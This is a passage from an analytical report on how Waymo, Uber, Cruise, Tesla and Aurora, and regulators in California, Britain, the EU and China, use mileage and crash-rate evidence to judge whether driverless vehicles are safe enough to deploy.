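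A mileage cap limits the expected number of collisions, which is the collision rate multiplied by the miles driven. Suppose the reviewers believe a release has a 90% chance of causing 2 collisions per million miles and a 10% chance of causing 10 because of a fault nobody has found. The probability-weighted average is 2.8, below a human benchmark of 4. If Waymo immediately let the release drive 20 million miles, it should expect 40 collisions at the lower rate or 200 at the higher one. With a cap of 1 million miles, it should expect 2 or 10.

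The first million miles also help show which rate is right. Suppose the company stops the release if it has 6 or more collisions in that distance, and lifts the cap otherwise. A release with the higher rate would be stopped about 93% of the time, and one with the lower rate less than 2% of the time. The expected number of collisions from a release with the higher rate over the whole 20 million miles would fall from 200 to about 23.

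Serious crashes are harder to detect this way. A release with one serious crash per 2 million miles would be more than twice as dangerous as the human drivers in Waymo's benchmark, yet it would have about a 61% chance of driving its first million miles without one. The cap would still limit the expected number of serious crashes to 0.5, but having none would be weak grounds for lifting it.

A cap protects the public as a whole more than it protects any one passenger, whose risk on a given trip is the same whether the fleet drives 1 million miles or 100 million. It can keep total harm small even if the release is less safe than human drivers, so Waymo also needs the comparison with human drivers.

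The division of miles between cities works in much the same way. Suppose the worst plausible rate is 3 collisions per million miles in a city Waymo knows well and 10 in a new one. Splitting a million miles equally would give 6.5 expected collisions in the worst case, and driving 90% of them in the familiar city would give 3.7. Favarò and colleagues note that one city can have much heavier rain than another even when both fall within the approved conditions.

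Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, proposed expanding paid passenger service to more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, and adding a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo wrote that its technology was "highly transferable", but that it would validate the system in each new area before driverless operation, monitor the results and expand in steps. A footnote cited its crash record from the places where it already operated. That record is relevant to San Diego, but Waymo has to use the local validation to determine how well it applies there.

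### Checking the prediction

During the rollout, Waymo adds monitoring and compares the results with the prediction it used to approve the release. On-call engineers can take all or part of the fleet off the road at any hour.

If the predicted rate is 2 collisions per million miles, Waymo's present fleet should have about 48 collisions in six weeks, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 28%. By then Waymo may have another release ready. Waymo can confirm the predicted rate of serious injuries only by combining data from many releases, if at all.

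Waymo publishes measured crash rates but not the predictions it made for each release, so outsiders cannot compare the two. The closest public substitute is to compare Waymo's supervised driving around Phoenix in 2019, which had 7.7 contacts per million miles, including simulated ones, with its first million driverless miles, which had 20. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Waymo did not offer the 2019 rate as a forecast for the later miles, which its cars drove with newer software and probably on busier streets. The gap therefore does not show that Waymo's predictions are poor, but it does show why the conditions attached to a prediction matter as much as the predicted rate.

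### When one event stops a release

A release can fail its review even when all its average event rates are acceptable. Suppose the imaginary release fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes on a crosswalk, and the safety driver stops the car. If the simulation shows that the car would have hit the pedestrian at low speed, the S1 rate rises from 2.0 to 2.2 per million miles, still far below 4. But if engineers can reproduce the failure, they know the software will make the same mistake on other crosswalks. They judge the bug by its worst plausible outcome, a death, and pass it to the managers who track unresolved risks.

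Favarò and colleagues write that an unreasonable level of risk seldom comes down to one failing indicator, but they add in a footnote that single events have blocked an entire deployment and restricted one already under way. They do not say what happened in either case.

The footnote adds that no criterion formally takes priority over the others. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues wrote that failure to meet stated targets would delay approval. The two papers do not make clear whether the board could approve a release that missed its collision-rate target but did well on everything else. Such an exception may be reasonable, for example if a few doubtful simulated collisions caused the miss, but the target would be less reassuring if the board made exceptions often.

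### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can repeat the comparison with human drivers, as IIHS did, but they can check much less about Waymo's decision to approve a particular release. Waymo does not publish its targets, and readers of the 2025 paper cannot tell how much better than human drivers a release must be, how confident the board must be, or how large the first mileage cap is.

Waymo gives several reasons for this. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. The criteria are still changing, and the right target depends on the city, the vehicle and the size of the fleet. In 2020 Waymo also called its specific test scenarios and measures proprietary.

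Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists at nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat* and found that they used different criteria to decide when testing was sufficient. Publishing a number too early could encourage companies to aim for it and neglect what it leaves out. But neither problem prevents Waymo from disclosing the targets it already uses, with a warning that they apply only to its own fleet. Other companies and regulators would probably find it easier to agree on benchmarks if they could see some.

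A separate team at Waymo, led by certified safety experts, writes the safety case and challenges the methods behind it. The methodology owners review the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. These checks should catch many honest mistakes. But everyone involved works for Waymo, which benefits from expansion, and colleagues may share assumptions. Quartz (2026) reported in July that critics were calling for more independent evaluations of Waymo's safety.

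Waymo (2025) announced in November 2025 that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and checked that Waymo applied its procedures consistently. They found that the programme followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and met an international standard for structuring them. This is useful evidence that Waymo follows an orderly process. In its announcement, however, Waymo did not mention any check of the numerical targets or of any individual release, and a company can follow a sound procedure and still use a target that is too lenient.

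Outside scrutiny is more necessary where the state does little of its own. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) reports that operators in Michigan attest to their own safe operation, without state review of the operational design domain, and that Wyoming issues no approval.

An auditor bound by confidentiality could check more without making Waymo publish its test scenarios. For a sample of releases, the auditor could confirm that the board set the targets before the results came in, list the targets each release missed, and compare the predicted collision rates with the actual rates on the road.

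## How Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Aurora have used mileage evidence

Waymo uses the predicted collision rate as one of twelve criteria. Uber, Cruise, Tesla and the truck developer Aurora have also cited miles driven to argue that their vehicles could drive without a person at the wheel. These four companies counted different events over different kinds of driving, so nobody can rank them by their published figures.

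### Uber's miles per intervention

In early 2017 Uber's self-driving unit tracked its progress with three measures, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. The first, miles per intervention, counted every takeover by a safety driver. The second counted only takeovers that avoided possible harm or damage. The third counted "bad experiences" such as harsh braking.

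In the week ending 8 March 2017, Uber's safety drivers took over once every 0.8 miles, slightly more often than in late January (Morris, 2017). The fleet was driving over 20,000 miles a week, so the drivers must have taken over about 25,000 times that week.

A year later, Uber wanted its test cars in Arizona to average 13 miles between takeovers, but they often fell short, according to internal documents described in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018). Waymo's cars in California had averaged nearly 5,600 miles per intervention, partly because Waymo's figure left out routine takeovers. Still, 13 miles can only have been an interim target, because at that rate a human would need to take over in about a third of 5-mile taxi rides.

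Uber's plans were much more ambitious than this figure supported. According to Lee (2018), the company intended to seek approval by December 2018 for a self-driving service in Arizona and had ordered 24,000 Volvos for its driverless programme. It mostly stopped carrying passengers in its test cars so that the safety drivers could accumulate miles, according to Dailymotion's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*.

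In autumn 2017 Uber also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until then the second person had recorded the system's mistakes on a laptop. Uber told federal investigators that a new tablet had made this task simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars. The change also left nobody in the car to notice if the safety driver stopped watching the road.

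Business Insider reported that Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives" because staff might feel pressure not to take control when they should. Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said that only a few people had these bonuses and that it had since abolished them.

Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed its leaders on 13 March 2018 to warn them about collisions. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles", according to Fortune (2018). That rate is 67 events per million miles. Five years later, Cruise estimated nearly the same rate, 65 per million miles, as its benchmark for human ride-hail drivers, though the two counts probably included different kinds of events.

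### What the Tempe crash exposed

Five days after Miller's email, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time the label changed it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict where she was going. It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait one second and to leave emergency braking to the safety driver. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and took the wheel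 0.02 seconds before impact.

Uber's fleet had driven that test route about 50,000 times. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* gives the route's length as 11.2 miles, so the fleet had covered about 560,000 miles on one loop. Safety drivers told the investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the system was driving. They had presumably been compensating for the fault by taking over the braking or steering. A count of all interventions gives these takeovers the same weight as one for a badly parked truck or one made 0.02 seconds before a fatal impact.

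The collision record also gave little warning. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Other vehicles hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two, a bent post and a parked car. A reader of the 37 reports could reasonably have concluded that other drivers were the main danger. Miller had written that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February 2018 alone, so he must have been counting more than the incidents on Uber's official list.

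NTSB mostly criticised Uber's safety practices rather than its use of event rates. Uber's self-driving unit had a technical system-safety team, but no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risks of public-road tests. It could check on safety drivers through a camera in the car, but rarely did. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's path, that braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

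The NTSB concluded that an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving unit contributed to the crash. It pointed out that a system still in development is expected to fail, so the safety of a test depends on the layers of protection around it. Removing the second crew member let Uber drive more test miles but took away one of those layers.

Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission to test there. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018), Uber's self-assessment in autumn 2018 called for "tractable, credible metrics" of safe driving but didn't fully develop any. Uber resumed testing that December, with two people in every car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. In July 2019 it published what Quartz called the industry's first safety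 case. It sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in early 2021.

### Cruise's first million driverless miles

Cruise had stronger evidence than Uber because it counted collisions in driverless operation. By February 2023 its cars had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly all of them in San Francisco. Cruise listed 36 collisions, one of which caused a reported injury, and said its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers would have had in a comparable environment. Later that year it raised the figure to 65%.

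The cars' record had not changed between the two announcements. Cruise first compared it with an approximate human rate of one collision per 20,000 miles, or 50 per million. The University of Michigan then completed its study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, which UMTRI (2023) describes as limited to Cruise's initial target area, and the benchmark became 64.9 per million. Both percentages imply about 23 collisions by Cruise's cars:

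50 × (1 − 0.54) = 23

64.9 × (1 − 0.65) ≈ 23

Cruise explained that it had tried to match what its sensors detect with what the human study could detect, which would account for the difference between 36 and 23. This adjustment is reasonable, but if Cruise had counted all 36 collisions, its reduction against the final benchmark would have been only 45%.

Cruise made two further comparisons, and both rest on very small numbers:

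| Cruise's claim | Human benchmark, per million miles | Implied number of Cruise collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% fewer collisions | 64.9 | 23 |
| 94% fewer as the primary contributor | 32.5 | 2 |
| 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury | 11.8 | 3 |

Cruise derived the second benchmark by halving 64.9, on the assumption that human drivers are primarily responsible for half of the collisions they are in. It judged responsibility for its own collisions case by case. On the third claim, Cruise had three collisions where human drivers would have had about 12. This is good evidence of some improvement, but the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 25% to 95%.

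Chen and Shladover, the Berkeley researchers who compared driverless cars with Uber's human drivers, found a much less favourable rate of 61 crashes per million miles, based on 44 Cruise crashes in about 727,000 driverless miles up to August 2023. That is only 7% below Cruise's own benchmark and about four times the Uber drivers' rate. It is probably too high, because the researchers included even the slightest crashes and because Cruise says it had already passed a million miles by February. But they also note that driverless cars drove mostly at night, when fewer people are on the streets, which would have lowered Cruise's rate.

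Cruise used its figures to argue for growth. It said it was "more committed than ever" to expanding across the country and expected its driverless mileage to double by mid-2023. In August, California allowed it to expand its paid driverless service in San Francisco.

### The October 2023 crash

In the crash of 2 October 2023 described earlier, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise maintained that its car could not have avoided hitting her. The dragging was a separate failure in the car's response to the collision.

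Cruise then failed to explain this to the authorities. It initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting her and left out the dragging, according to documents cited by Fortune (2024). In several meetings it played a video, or tried to, but connection problems kept some officials from seeing the pullover. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Cruise's staff did not mention the pullover.

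The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the state's Public Utilities Commission suspended the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). Smart Cities Dive reported that the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired, found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that Cruise's owner, General Motors (GM), was also a client of the firm, and that the firm's report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business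 the following month, citing the time and money it would take to expand in a crowded market.

None of this disproves Cruise's collision rate. One more collision in a million miles would have raised it from 23 to 24, whether or not the car moved after the impact, because the rate measures only how often collisions happen. The comparison of collisions for which Cruise was mainly responsible might have excluded the event, because another driver started it.

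The crash exposed a software fault, and Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of what happened. That incomplete account matters for the mileage evidence because outsiders relied on Cruise to report its miles, decide which of its 36 collisions were comparable with human ones, and judge who had caused them. After October 2023 they had good reason to check that work, even if every number was correct.

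### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla has by far the most miles, but nearly all of them come from customers supervising its Full Self-Driving system (FSD). In its safety reports, Tesla defines a "major collision" as one in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and counts a crash against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. The five-second rule is sensible, because otherwise a driver who took over just before a crash would remove it from FSD's record. Tesla claims nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have.

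Motorhead (2026), a critic who tallies federal crash reports, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's safety record is getting worse. In the first nine months of 2026, Tesla reported 950 crashes in which driver assistance was in use and airbags deployed, 414 of them off the highway. The implied total for the same months of 2025 is about 350. Motorhead says crashes grew faster than mileage and notes that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42%.

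The shift toward city driving, which is harder, explains very little of the increase in crashes. If those mileage shares apply to the driving that produced the crashes, and the crash rate on each kind of road had stayed at the previous year's level, the extra city driving would have raised the overall rate by less than 2%. Most of the increase must come from more driving, or from more crashes per mile on both kinds of road.

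Neither side's figures give the rate for the same software without a driver, because a supervised crash needs two failures. The system has to make a dangerous mistake and the driver has to miss it. Two invented systems can have the same supervised record for opposite reasons:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistake by the software | every 10,000 miles | every 1 million miles |
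| Mistakes that the driver corrects | 99.8% | 80% |
| Crashes with a driver | one per 5 million miles | one per 5 million miles |
| Crashes without a driver, if every mistake leads to one | one per 10,000 miles | one per 1 million miles |

System A is a hundred times as dangerous once the driver leaves. The different correction rates are plausible because people watch a system closely when it often errs and relax when it rarely does, as the safety driver in Tempe did. Customers also choose when to use FSD and may switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, whereas a driverless car has to handle those conditions or stop.

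Tesla could estimate the driverless rate with counterfactual simulations of its drivers' takeovers. A total number of miles is no substitute.

Tesla's leaders have named mileage totals as milestones. In 2016 Elon Musk, the chief executive, expected worldwide regulatory approval to require about 6 billion miles. In January 2026 he wrote that safe unsupervised driving needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Two weeks later, with a little over 7 billion miles driven on Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company began removing the human monitors from its robotaxis.

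The 10 billion miles are a guess at how much data the software needs to learn from. Reaching that total would not show how well the software has learned, because software that learns badly would reach it too.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis, which use a modified version of FSD, began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in the front seat. The first cars without a monitor followed on 22 January 2026. By Motorhead's count of the federal reports, the service had 43 crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The driverless fleet covered nearly 2 million miles in that time.

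That is about 12 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 8 to 18. It is about three times the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the IIHS study, but this compares company reports with police records, the same mistake that made Waymo look four times as dangerous as human drivers. Against Cruise's benchmark for human ride-hail drivers, the same rate would be about 80% lower. Neither benchmark fits Tesla's cities or the current reporting rules, so Motorhead's title overstates what the crash count shows.

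Injuries would make a better comparison, but there are hardly any. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that put somebody in hospital. If that was the only injury crash, the upper confidence bound on the injury crash rate is 2.4 per million miles. This is below the average human benchmark for Waymo's cities, 3.77, but above the benchmark for Phoenix, 1.95.

Motorhead also reports a surge, from 3 driverless crashes a month between May and July to 9 in August and 6 in September. Whether this means the cars drove worse depends on how fast the fleet's mileage was growing. If the cars drove half of their May-to-September miles in August and September, then even with an unchanged crash rate, at least 15 of the 24 crashes would fall in those two months about 15% of the time. The increase is a reason to look closely at the individual crashes, but it is not yet strong evidence that the cars drove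 worse.

The accounts of individual crashes show, as the rate does not, that a remote operator was driving the robotaxi in five of the 43. Three of those five crashes happened after 22 January. In at least four, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports by Waymo and Zoox.

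An analyst measuring how well the software drives might exclude these crashes because a person was steering, but someone deciding whether to ride should include them because remote driving is part of the service. It would help to know how many miles the remote operators drove. Five crashes would be alarming over 1,000 miles but fairly ordinary for a robotaxi fleet over 500,000.

Tesla had not reached its own milestone when it removed the monitors in January, so the milestone cannot have been the basis for that decision. Tesla may have used other criteria internally, but it did not announce a crash rate that the monitored cars had to achieve first, or one at which it would bring the monitors back.

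### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora instead made the launch of its trucks depend on completing a safety case. In its public self-assessment, the company said it needed to help people understand "how the technology works, and why it's safe".

Aurora gave investors two measures of progress on its first route, between Dallas and Houston. The Autonomy Readiness Measure was the weighted share of claims in the safety case that the company had completed. The Autonomy Performance Indicator was roughly the share of miles that a truck could drive without on-site help.

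Aurora's performance indicator and readiness measure are not crash rates. The performance indicator falls if a truck gets a flat tyre and pulls over perfectly, but not if a truck passes too close to a stopped car and carries on. The readiness measure can also be misleading just below 100%. If 990 of a safety case's 1,000 equally weighted claims are complete, the measure is 99%, but the ten incomplete claims might all concern people walking on the hard shoulder. Aurora therefore needed every claim to be complete before it could launch.

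In October 2024 Aurora postponed its driverless launch from the end of that year to April 2025 because it had not finished the work. It then closed the safety case and announced on 1 May that it had begun regular deliveries without a driver. By that date it had driven 1,200 driverless miles. Its trucks had previously hauled customers' freight for about 3 million supervised miles.

Three million miles were far too few to support a claim about deaths, but they could support narrower claims, such as that the trucks merge properly or detect debris in time. The safety case had to connect those narrower claims with evidence from simulation, track tests and engineering analysis.

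Within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which builds the trucks, because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora said that the observer was not needed for safety and that its system remained responsible for all the driving, and it kept counting the miles as driverless. But an observer who could brake in an emergency might still prevent a collision, so those miles are slightly weaker evidence about risk than miles with an empty cab.

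In February 2026 Aurora reported more than 250,000 driverless miles and no collisions that it attributed to its system. The upper confidence bound is 12 such collisions per million miles, so the trucks could still be far worse than human drivers. The count also depends on how collisions are attributed. If a car hits the back of an Aurora truck that has braked sharply, someone has to decide whether the truck contributed. Attributing one such collision to the system would change the count from zero to one, which is a large difference over so few miles.

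### Rules fixed in advance

Mileage had a different relation to each company's decision:

| Company | What it counted | Over which miles | Stated target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Takeovers by safety drivers | Supervised tests | 13 miles per intervention | Seek approval for an Arizona service in 2018 |
| Cruise | Collisions | First million driverless miles | Fewer than human ride-hail drivers | Expand its driverless service in 2023 |
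| Tesla | Airbag crashes and total miles | Customers' supervised driving | About 10 billion miles | Remove robotaxi monitors in 2026 |
| Aurora | Completed safety claims | Supervised freight runs, with other tests | All claims complete | Launch driverless trucks in 2025 |

Uber set a target in advance, but missing it did not change the company's plans, and reaching it would not have shown that the cars were ready. Cruise chose a much more relevant event to measure, but it published its benchmark only after driving the miles, and it gave no collision rate in its announcement at which it would stop expanding. Tesla's milestone was an amount of driving with no limit on crashes, and the company went ahead before reaching it.

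Aurora came closest to having a binding rule, and the postponement suggests that it took the rule seriously. But the rule concerned whether the safety case was complete, and Aurora both wrote and judged that case. Outsiders can read its outline but cannot check whether the evidence for a given claim was strong enough.

A company can also set a rule for after launch, when it has driverless miles to count. Tesla could have promised in January to put the monitors back if its robotaxis had more than, say, 15 reportable crashes in their first million miles. People could have disputed that threshold, but everyone could have seen whether Tesla kept its promise.

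## How regulators treat mileage evidence

Regulators may require a minimum mileage before issuing a permit, consider the mileage record as one part of a safety case, monitor it for signs of trouble, or restrict a service because of what its cars did on the road. California does all four. No regulator in the United States, Britain or the European Union requires every driverless service to meet one fixed crash rate before it carries passengers.

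### Miles as a condition of entry

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means any use outside a test programme. A company can't charge the public for rides in test vehicles.

A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger transport. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's latest rules do not change the commission's requirements. A company can have one permission without the other. In November 2025 the DMV enlarged the area where Waymo could drive, but Waymo's plans for San Diego still depended on the commission, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

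The DMV's new rules took their final form in April 2026. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* covers tests, and its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* covers deployment. Both set minimum distances on public roads for driverless vehicles. Heavy vehicles, those over 10,000 pounds, could not apply at all before, and they now have to drive much further than cars:

| What the company wants to do | Cars | Heavy trucks |
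|---|---|---|
| Test without a driver | 50,000 supervised miles | 500,000 supervised miles |
| Deploy without a driver | 50,000 driverless miles | 500,000 supervised and 500,000 driverless miles |
| Extend a deployment to new roads, areas or models | 25,000 miles of either kind | 250,000 miles, including 50,000 driverless in California |

Slow vehicles such as campus shuttles need only 10,000 miles at each stage. A truck company needs 500,000 miles at each stage, but it may drive up to 400,000 of them in other states if the roads and conditions are comparable and it submits the same reports that California would require. Aurora's 250,000 driverless miles in early 2026 could have met at most half of the driverless requirement.

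Fifty thousand miles is a very short distance for a statistical claim. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, so they would drive 50,000 miles without one about 81% of the time. A system with ten times that crash rate would do so 13% of the time. With no crashes in 50,000 miles, the upper confidence bound is still 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human rate.

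The truck requirement is more informative. A system with ten times that human crash rate would have about 20 crashes in 500,000 miles, so its higher rate would almost certainly be detected. This is only a rough guide, because trucks and cars have different crash rates. But half a million miles without a death would still be consistent with a death rate about 550 times RAND's human figure.

The rules also set no limit on how many crashes a vehicle may have during these miles. A company that drove 50,000 miles and hit ten parked cars would meet the distance requirement. The DMV could still refuse the permit, but only under its general power to reject an unreasonable risk.

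The mileage requirement works better as a check on experience than as a test of safety. It makes a company operate in the places it wants to serve and gives the DMV some records to examine. A system that fails every few thousand miles will probably fail during the required driving.

Driving 25,000 miles to add freeways to a permit is far too little to test how cars handle a rare hazard. The imaginary fleet described earlier met a freeway lane closed for construction 5 times per million miles. At that rate, a company would have only a 12% chance of meeting at least one closure in 25,000 miles, and its cars might handle that one correctly.

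The changes that require an amended deployment permit include a new vehicle model, a new type of road and an increase in top speed of more than 15 mph, but not a new software release. A company could therefore replace much of its driving software without driving the qualifying miles again, as long as the release changed nothing on the list. As a result, the miles behind a permit may come from software that no longer runs in any car. However, requiring new miles for every release would make frequent updates impractical, including those that fix faults.

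Under China's 2021 national rules for road tests, a vehicle could carry passengers or goods on trial only after 240 hours or 1,000 km (about 620 miles) of tests in the area without a traffic violation or an accident for which it was responsible. Autoware, the open-source system that crashed about once every 330 miles in the second Michigan simulation, would have about a 15% chance of driving that far without a crash. The distance option could also be completed much sooner than the 240 hours, since a car averaging 20 mph would cover 1,000 km in 31 hours.

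### Mileage as part of a safety case

California asks for a safety case at every permit stage. The company must describe how it has dealt with equipment failures, cyberattacks, the limits of a system that works as designed, and the risks of machine learning and daily operation. It also submits test data, including miles driven, collision reports and hard-braking events.

The DMV can calculate a collision rate from these data, but dividing the reported collisions by the reported miles could give the wrong answer. The company reports its total test miles up to the application, but its collision reports cover only the previous year. Suppose it drove 200,000 miles over four years, including 50,000 in the last year, when it had 2 collisions. Dividing 2 by 200,000 gives 10 collisions per million miles, but the rate for the last year was 40 per million. The DMV can avoid the error by using the company's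 monthly reports or asking for more information.

The California DMV must approve a complete application if the company's tests satisfy the agency that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The rules set no numerical limit for this risk. In an earlier round of rulemaking, motoring clubs told the DMV that they could not tell what data or criteria it used for its decisions. The new rules only partly address that complaint, because they specify what applicants must submit but not how good the results must be.

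During the consultation, the California DMV reduced how much companies must submit. It now asks them to describe their safety case and supporting evidence, because the evidence itself, it said, may be "highly technical and voluminous". It also dropped a proposal that companies send a revised safety case within ten business days of a material change. However, it may hire outside experts, who can read confidential material, to review a case.

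The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says the approach "preserves the self-certification model", in which the company certifies that it has tested its vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe. A good reviewer could still spot a weak argument, such as using suburban miles to support a downtown service, but would have to know to ask for the underlying data.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 House bill, proposed a national duty to prepare a safety case. This duty would apply even in states that do not review driverless services themselves. Its value would depend on whether federal officials had to examine the cases before deployment or could only ask for them after something went wrong.

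### Standards with and without a number

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for authorised vehicles. The principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads to be safer with them than without them. The Act doesn't specify an event rate for either aim.

The British standard is stricter than a comparison with the average motorist and harder to express as a rate because, as with sober drivers, nobody records how many miles careful people drive. An assessor can more easily ask what a careful driver would have done in a particular situation, as Waymo does with its model driver. The second aim fits mileage evidence better because it concerns the total effect on the roads.

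EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, comes closest to a numerical limit. The manufacturer must define its own criteria for acceptable risk, taking account of accident data and the performance of carefully driven vehicles. A note in the regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an overall criterion. The manufacturer may use another measure if it shows that the result avoids unreasonable risk.

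At an average of 20 mph, the suggested rate of one death per 10 million hours equals one death per 200 million miles, about half the rate RAND gives for human drivers. Demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 34 years for RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars. A manufacturer that adopts this rate therefore has to support it with simulation and analysis, and the approval authority has to judge those methods as well as the result.

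Many countries outside North America use United Nations rules for vehicle approval. Under UN Regulation 157, an automated lane-keeping system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation's driver models help determine which collisions count as preventable. The UN's broader framework for automated driving combines an audit of the manufacturer with track tests, road tests and monitoring in service. Manufacturers can use event rates as evidence, but neither text makes approval depend on one prescribed collision rate.

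| Rules | Standard | Numerical event rate |
|---|---|---|
| California | No unreasonable risk | Absent, though the state sets minimum miles |
| Britain's 2024 Act | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Absent from the Act |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturer's own criteria for acceptable risk | Suggested, with alternatives permitted |
| UN Regulation 157 | No foreseeable and preventable collisions | Permitted as evidence, not required |
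| China's 2021 trial rules | No violations or at-fault accidents over a set distance | Absent, though the rules set a minimum clean record |

A fixed numerical threshold would make decisions easier to predict and criticise. But a regulator would also have to specify which events and miles count, how much statistical confidence it requires and how to treat simulated collisions. Otherwise two companies could report the same rate for very different driving. The EU leaves most of those choices to the manufacturer, so its suggested figure is less strict than it looks.

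### Monitoring after the cars are on the road

Under American federal law, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without prior government approval. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA can test vehicles afterwards and order a recall if one fails a standard or has a safety defect. None of the standards covers how well a computer drives, so a conventional car with automated driving can meet all of them and still drive badly.

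NHTSA has considered for years how to evaluate automated driving systems. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* asked for ideas on how to define, assess and manage their performance objectively. In January 2025, its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposed a voluntary national evaluation programme, which a developer with a weak system could have stayed out of.

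NHTSA also plans a rule on performance assessment. A rule based on set test situations would have the same weakness as any pass rate, and one based on crash rates would require the mileage data that the agency decided this year not to collect.

Federal monitoring currently relies on crash reports under the Standing General Order. Investigators look for a pattern, such as several crashes with the same kind of object, and then demand videos, software details and mileage from the company. They can start without a crash rate, from a single report or a video on social media. But without rates, it is harder to notice a company whose crashes are all different but too frequent.

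California is better placed to notice this. A company with a deployment permit must report every quarter how far each vehicle drove in autonomous mode, and test fleets report every month. The state also receives the companies' federal crash reports for California. If NHTSA abolished its crash-reporting order, companies would still have to report to the state under the order's June 2025 version.

Suppose an operator drives 10 million miles in California each quarter and normally has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. The DMV would expect 7 crashes a quarter. If it opened an inquiry whenever there were 13 or more, it would raise a false alarm in about 3% of quarters. If an update doubled the crash rate, the DMV would notice in the first full quarter about 64% of the time. A doubling in the rate of fatal crashes would take far longer to detect.

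The state's reports on system failures and traffic violations can give an earlier warning. Companies must report a takeover after a system failure even if a simulation shows that the car would not have hit anything. When police issue a notice of a traffic violation, the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. These notices can arrive months before there are enough crashes to change a crash rate.

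### Recalls over particular behaviours

In the United States, a recall obliges the manufacturer to correct a safety defect, which for driverless cars often means updating the software. The defect must create an unreasonable risk, but neither NHTSA nor the company has to show that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers.

In 2025, for example, several Waymo cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. All American states require drivers to stop for these buses, at least on undivided roads, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a video from Atlanta showed one such incident. Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes between August and November, at least five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. In December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars.

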